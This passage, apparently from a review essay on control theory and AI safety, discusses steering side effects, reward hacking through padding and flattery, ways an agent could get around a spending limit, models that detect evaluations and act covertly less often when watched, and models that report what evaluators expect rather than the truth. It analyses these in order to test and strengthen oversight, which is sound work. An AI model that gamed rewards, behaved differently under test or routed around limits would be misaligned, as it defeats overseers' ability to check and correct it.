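*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movement. The controller adjusts the steering strength over time as the robot moves. Its integral term removes the lasting error that can arise when the steering conflicts with the model's original training objective. Its derivative term damps abrupt changes in steering strength, which can make the robot's path oscillate.

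*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses feedback to keep a model's activations out of an unsafe region instead of bringing them to a target. A classifier learns which activations are unsafe, and the controller calculates corrections as the model writes. The controller will enforce the boundary the classifier has learned even if it is in the wrong place.

### Side effects that the loop does not measure

A loop that regulates one feature does not protect the model's other abilities. Skifstad and colleagues tested this by tuning each method for its main task and then checking other scores. When they steered Qwen2.5-32B towards truthful answers, a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 55 to 85, but the model's MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4. PID with live feedback raised the combined score only to 79, but MMLU fell less, to 79.2. On Llama-3-8B, optimal control raised the combined score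 by 17 points with no loss on MMLU. In the toxicity test on Gemma-2-2B, MMLU hardly changed, but the text became less fluent as measured by perplexity, which rose from 9.0 to 12.3. Perplexity is higher when the text is harder for a second language model to predict.

An exam such as MMLU can also miss an important side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed general knowledge scores by less than 5 percent but made the models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a learned correction can remove much of the harmful component while mostly keeping the intended effect. The researchers had to know about the side effect and measure it before they could learn that correction.

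*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects of steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. Methods with an adjustable strength generally did more damage as they achieved more of the intended effect. When the full range of side effects was counted, no activation method beat a plain written instruction on both effect and damage.

### When the feature moves but the behaviour does not

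Live feedback can hold a feature at its target, but this is useful only if the feature causes the behaviour. In one test, Skifstad and colleagues used a feedback controller to steer models away from refusing harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B stopped refusing altogether but complied with only 14 percent of the requests. The researchers suggest that the model represents compliance separately from refusal.

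A steering vector can also work for a reason other than the one its name implies. Suppose a model must judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and steering makes it answer "contradiction" more often. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that if the vector points from the output word "entailment" towards "contradiction", adding it is equivalent to shifting the scores from which the model calculates the two words' probabilities by a fixed amount, regardless of the sentences. The model would then recognise contradictions no better than before. A test in which the correct answers use different words could show whether steering improves recognition or only favours the word "contradiction".

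Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. Each type had the desired effect on average, but the effects varied widely and were often reversed. Steering was more reliable when the differences between contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well.

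Feedback on the feature doesn't correct such a sign error. If increasing the feature makes the answers to some prompts worse, the controller will still bring the feature exactly to its target and so reliably make those answers worse. It would have to measure the answers to detect the error.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed steering attempts into types. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 percent of failures depending on the kind of concept, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to missing knowledge, meaning the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. Live feedback would respond by pushing harder, but there may be no encoded concept to bring out. In another 10 to 27 percent of failures, the model was so sensitive to small changes at the chosen layer that steering had almost no systematic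 effect.

Steering can also fail on new inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues showing that vectors often transfer poorly to unfamiliar prompts, or even to slightly reworded ones. Skifstad and colleagues had more success with toxicity, where directions from one set of prompts also worked on a separate collection of online comments. Better measurement when building the vector may help. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed in three models and changed only the activations used to build the vector. Success rates changed substantially, and the best vectors came from activations at moments when the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text that merely contained it.

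### Rewards that follow a correlate

Training on ratings changes the weights, so its effects persist without any intervention during use. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model acts as the sensor in this feedback loop.

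The sensor can learn the wrong quantity even if it predicts every recorded choice. Suppose raters care only about how informative an answer is, but in all the recorded pairs, each extra unit of information comes with one extra unit of length. A reward model that scores

w × information + (1 − w) × length

fits equally well for any w between 0 and 1. The thermostat's records left a and b undetermined in the same way.

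The difference appears when training starts to change the answers. A real improvement of one unit raises information and length by one unit each, so it adds one point to the score whatever w is. Padding that adds three units of length and no information adds 3(1 − w) points. If w is 0.2, that is 2.4 points, so training favours padding over real improvement. The score keeps rising, and a developer who watches only the score will think the control is working. This is an example of Goodhart's law, in which training pushes the language model towards whatever raises the metric most easily. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links such reward hacking to causal misidentification, and cites several studies in which models improved their scores significantly just by writing longer answers.

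*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) created the problem deliberately. Each question listed five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the right answer was the odd one out. A reward model trained only on questions with four fruits, for example, could learn either to pick the odd item or to prefer anything that isn't a fruit. Both rules give the right answer to every training question. On questions with four vegetables, the second rule usually doesn't distinguish between the items. The ordinary reward model often did no better than chance (one in five) on these questions, so it had probably learned the second rule.

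When the same paper's method also gave the reward model questions from the new category, without the answers, the reward model learned the intended rule. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers knew in advance which new category mattered. A developer who doesn't know what kind of answer training will produce can't collect examples of it beforehand.

### Correcting the reward model

Other methods try to separate the causes of a preference from its correlates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train the reward model so that its score stays the same when an irrelevant variable changes. They report less bias from length, flattery and other correlates on artificial and real data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into one part sufficient to predict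 the reward and another that holds features such as length and style, then calculates the score from the first part alone.

The developer has to decide which features are irrelevant, and that decision is a causal assumption. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes one approach that treats every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as spurious. This would remove a bias towards long answers, but it would also remove a real preference for clear writing. Length is sometimes a real cause of preference too, for example when someone asks for a detailed explanation. A reward model that ignores length completely would avoid the false causal link but miss this real one.

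*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) claims that data can identify the relevant hidden factors even without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. The proof relies on assumptions about how the data were generated. Any theorem of this kind has to exclude the example above, in which length and information always vary together, because no method can use those records to tell the two apart.

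The developer could run an experiment by padding some answers without adding information and asking raters to compare the two versions. This would vary length independently of information, providing the excitation that the original records lacked. Collecting new ratings during training would have a similar effect, because raters would see the padded answers that the language model had learned to write. The raters' feedback could correct the structural error in the reward model, the consequences of which get worse when the language model is trained on the reward model's feedback alone.

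New ratings don't help if the raters are the source of the error. Suppose people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them. Flattery then causes higher ratings, so even a reward model that perfectly captured what causes the ratings would reward it. The developer could discover the problem only by measuring something else, such as whether people who followed the advice were better off.

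## Judging a claim that an advanced AI system is under control

A claim that an AI system is under control often leaves out what is being controlled and how anyone knows. Suppose the manager of a block of flats lets an AI agent buy heating fuel, and says the agent is under control because its bank account has a spending limit of £1,000 a week. A reviewer could examine this claim in five steps.

1. Name the controlled quantity. Nobody can measure "safety" directly, but the manager can measure the building's weekly spending on fuel. The reviewer should also ask whether the agent can alter the measurement.

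2. List every causal path that the claim assumes to be present or absent. The manager assumes that the bank blocks payments above the limit. The manager also assumes that the agent has no other way to spend money, such as ordering on credit or persuading a caretaker to pay.

3. Ask how someone tested each path by intervention. The manager can attempt a payment of £1,001, and can send a supplier an order from the agent's email address to see whether the supplier delivers on credit. Months of records without a credit order would show only that the agent had not placed one.

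4. State the error that the design tolerates. If the bank takes a day to count each payment and the agent can spend £300 a day, weekly spending can reach £1,300. The manager has to decide whether that is acceptable.

5. Ask what changes as the system becomes more capable. The present agent may write emails too clumsy to persuade the caretaker, but its replacement may not. Any assumption about what the agent is unable to do needs a new test after each upgrade.

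The hardest claim to check is that a system has no path around a limit, because nobody can test a path that nobody has thought of. The list of paths to test should therefore come partly from people who are trying to get around the limit. A developer who tests an agent on a supposedly isolated computer network is also relying on there being no path out, and should try to get out of the network before letting the agent in.

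### Tests that influence the result

Most evidence about AI systems comes from trying them out. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day.

A million miles without a test driver intervening is weak evidence that a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles, even in similar conditions. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The rate could also rise later if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

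An AI system can respond to the fact that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

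A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to vary that recognition to see whether it has an effect. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* and reported causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated.

Suppose a system fails on 1 percent of real tasks but never on a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, 1,000 tests will produce one failure on average instead of ten. Running more tests of the same kind will not remove this bias. A tester can look for it by giving the system the same task with and without the signs of a test, but this covers only the signs the tester has thought of.

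### Perrier's case for formal control theory

Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware to government policy. He proposes that the controller at each layer guarantee limits on that layer's behaviour, so that the layer above can treat it as a well-modelled system to control. A reviewer could use these limits to work out how much error each layer passes on.

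His worked example joins two layers, training and output. It builds on the toy equations from the previous section, in which a behaviour score, such as toxicity, is a fixed weighted sum of the model's weights plus noise. A linear-quadratic regulator chooses the training updates, and a Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score.

The controlled quantity is clearly the weights w, which the regulator is meant to bring to target values w*. However, the printed control law, u = −Kw, does not contain w*. With one weight and equal penalties for error and effort, each update reduces the weight to 38 percent of its previous value. If the target is 4 and the weight starts at 5, the next values are 1.91, 0.73 and 0.28. Replacing w with w − w* in the law gives 4.38, 4.15 and 4.06 instead.

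The combined version of the example has the same omission, so changing the permitted toxicity would not change the controller. Its filter also predicts that each update moves the weights in the opposite direction from the one given by the plant's equation. These slips in a short illustration are easy to correct, but they would matter in a real controller.

A more serious problem is that the example assumes the weights are hidden and their effect on behaviour is known. In fact, a developer can read every weight but doesn't know how the weights together produce toxic text. The filter therefore estimates values that the developer could look up, and it relies on a relationship between weights and behaviour that nobody knows.

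Even if the relationship between the weights and the score were known, one score could reveal only one combination of the weights. Suppose there are two weights and the score depends only on the first. If every update adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight, the second weight will typically have drifted by 1 after 10,000 updates, and the filter will have no information about the drift. If that weight affects how readily the model reveals private data, that behaviour will drift too.

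Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for control theory. He replies that robust and stochastic control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that even approximate models can provide useful safety limits. But a robust guarantee requires a limit on how wrong the approximate model can be, and he gives none in his example for the step from weights to behaviour. The steering experiments described earlier support his general position better, because the researchers measured how activations responded and corrected them while the language model was running.

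### Proofs that depend on a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

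"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics are at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

This approach makes a reviewer's first two steps much easier, since the specification names the controlled quantity and the world model lists the causal paths. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. That requirement needs the most scrutiny, because a proof cannot reveal a causal path missing from its model.

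Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Guaranteeing 99 percent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.001 percent. The formula doesn't show how to measure ε, which is especially difficult if the error is a missing variable that hasn't mattered so far.

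A model can allow for things it cannot predict, such as what tenants will do, by including everything that might happen. The verifier then has to prove safety in every case, which restricts what the system may do. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that the most permissive safe guard accepts an action only if the action is acceptable in every world that fits the observations. Adding possible worlds can therefore make the guard refuse more actions, but never fewer.

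Suppose a thermometer shows that a room is four degrees too cold, and a controller signals for more heat. A guard whose world model places the thermometer in the room will allow it. If the model also allows that someone may have moved the thermometer to an unheated hall, the reading is also consistent with a room that is already too hot, so the guard must block the extra heat even if the room really is cold.

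### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not cause the Mars lander Perseverance's software to fail, but the guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

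Dickson expects living things to be much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He values formal verification as one method among several, but would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why.

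*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Models can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber, and the robot could then play real matches against people. However, this simplification had no certified error limit, as the paper acknowledges. A safety guarantee needs such a limit because it depends on the model's worst error, and the robot's success shows only that the model is usually accurate enough.

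The reply also proposes protection against errors in the model. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two differ. In one version of this design, the verifier only has to show that the main controller never takes the system beyond the point where the backup could recover it.

The unstable plant from earlier, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), shows why this design still needs a safety margin for errors in the model. Its input cannot exceed one unit in either direction, so the backup can recover from any error smaller than 5. If the error is 4 and the main controller chooses an input of zero, the model predicts an error of 4.8, so the verifier allows that input. But if the true growth factor is 1.25, the error becomes 5, and even the strongest correction then leaves an error of 5.25. The monitor detects the discrepancy one step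 too late for the backup to recover.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow for the kind of model they need, because a guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while a plan requires an accurate model of only one route to a goal. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, where people can't audit it.

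The most convincing argument from proponents of world models is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A reviewer can then test specific assumptions, which may still be false.

### Guaranteed safe AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on this approach since 2024. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without this funding.

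In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme focuses instead on making society more resilient.

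Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal proof has already succeeded. In an earlier US military research programme, verified software components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Proofs have historically required far more work for larger software, and Ammann expects AI to reduce that work.

The programme has thus moved towards claims that are easier to support. Proving that a program meets its specification requires a model of the programming language and the computer, but usually not of human society. However, it doesn't show that the AI system which wrote the program is under control. The more ambitious goal needs verifiable models of how AI affects its environment, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described these as challenging to construct.

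Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. She also lists as an open question whether the most advanced AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Asking the system what it knows

If an AI system understands its environment better than its developers do, they could try asking it what its actions will cause. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether training can guarantee honest answers about latent variables, which are variables that the people asking cannot observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable, even if that value is wrong.

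Suppose developers train a system to judge whether programs contain faults, and a human engineer marks its answers. An honest system reports its own best guess. What Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator reports what it predicts the engineer would conclude. If both systems are highly capable and the engineer is always right about the training programs, the systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only on a program with a fault the engineer would miss, where the honest system reports the fault and the simulator reports that the program is correct.

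The main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If a training method selects only for optimal performance throughout the training conditions, it may produce the simulator. The same problem arose with the thermostat's records, which fitted two models that implied opposite actions.

A second theorem shows that imperfect marking can be worse. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, the simulator earns more reward than the honest system, and every system that performs optimally is a simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system can't learn to reproduce them.

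The theorems assume that questions concern only the values of variables, that the system and its developers share the same list of variables, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only through lack of information. Friedl and colleagues call the last assumption overly optimistic. The second theorem also assumes that the system's decision affects its reward only directly, as does the 2024 world-model theorem it relies on.

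The main theorem proves that training may produce a simulator, but doesn't give the probability. The theorem covers only training methods that favor neither simulators nor honest systems, so it doesn't apply to a method that tends to produce honest ones. But developers would need evidence that their method has this tendency, and the system's answers during training cannot provide it.

Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on the system's internal workings as well as its answers. Developers can also make latent variables observable, as Johann Galle did for Neptune's position when he found the planet with a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a developer who inserts a subtle fault into a program knows the right answer even if the engineer would miss the fault. Adding such programs to the training data would expose a system that only imitates the engineer, but it would not show how the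 system answers questions that neither the developer nor the engineer can check.

### Whether a controller must understand what it controls

The good regulator theorem, as explained earlier, doesn't require a regulator to contain a model of the plant. It therefore doesn't support the premise that a controller cannot control what it cannot model, which some critics use to argue that people can't control an AI system much more capable than themselves. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, relies partly on the theorem. *The Verification Gap*, a forum post, also cites it and concludes that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee.

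Yampolskiy also uses the law of requisite variety, which limits what a controller with few possible responses can achieve. Suppose there are six kinds of weather, and at any fixed heater setting each kind produces a different room temperature. A controller with three settings can't reduce the six temperatures to fewer than two. This is a real limit, but it applies only to differences that affect the controlled quantity. If snow and hail cool the room equally, the controller doesn't need separate responses to them.

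A stronger version of Yampolskiy's argument concerns permanent safety. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets it out as premises drawn from an interview: AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, they will encounter malicious people, and there is no second attempt after an existential disaster. Permanent safety would therefore require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Yampolskiy compares this to building a perpetual motion machine.

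The argument shows why a small yearly risk can be unacceptable. A constant risk of 1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster for a century, and that chance keeps falling. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. The conclusion depends on whether safety can improve faster than capabilities create new dangers, which the premises don't settle. Not every bug causes a disaster, because a backup controller can correct some of them. Perpetual motion would violate a law of physics, but the analogy doesn't identify a comparable law that rules out control.

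Computer scientists have proved limits on checking an AI system's actions in advance. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. For any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related theorem for a gatekeeper that must ensure, among other things, that a program never reveals a secret and eventually answers every request.

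These theorems concern gatekeepers that must judge arbitrary programs correctly. They don't rule out a gatekeeper that runs only programs from a restricted class it can verify, though it would refuse many safe programs. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this point, arguing that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. These refusals may be a serious drawback if competitors accept programs that the gatekeeper would refuse.

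Controllers with partial models can also succeed if the task is narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that no controller can counter every possible change in its environment, so being in control can't mean controlling every component. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company doesn't decide how its drivers steer. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people can judge some uses of AI by testing the whole device. By the paper's standard, a self-driving taxi is safe if it is expected to have a better safety record than human drivers and nobody can sabotage it.

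Sheep, however, do not study the shepherd's methods and look for ways around them. *AI and World Models* also counts a neural network as safe for scientific research if a competent scientist checks its output. The network may no longer be safe once its mistakes are too subtle for the scientist to find, as with the engineer who marks the programs.

The limit on the fuel-buying agent works without any model of how the agent reasons. The bank rejects a payment of £1,001 whether the agent made an arithmetic mistake or is following an elaborate plan. But the manager needs an accurate model of the ways the agent could spend money, and a more capable agent may have more ways to do so. If the next version could open its own account or hire someone by email, the manager would have to test those routes before relying on the limit again.
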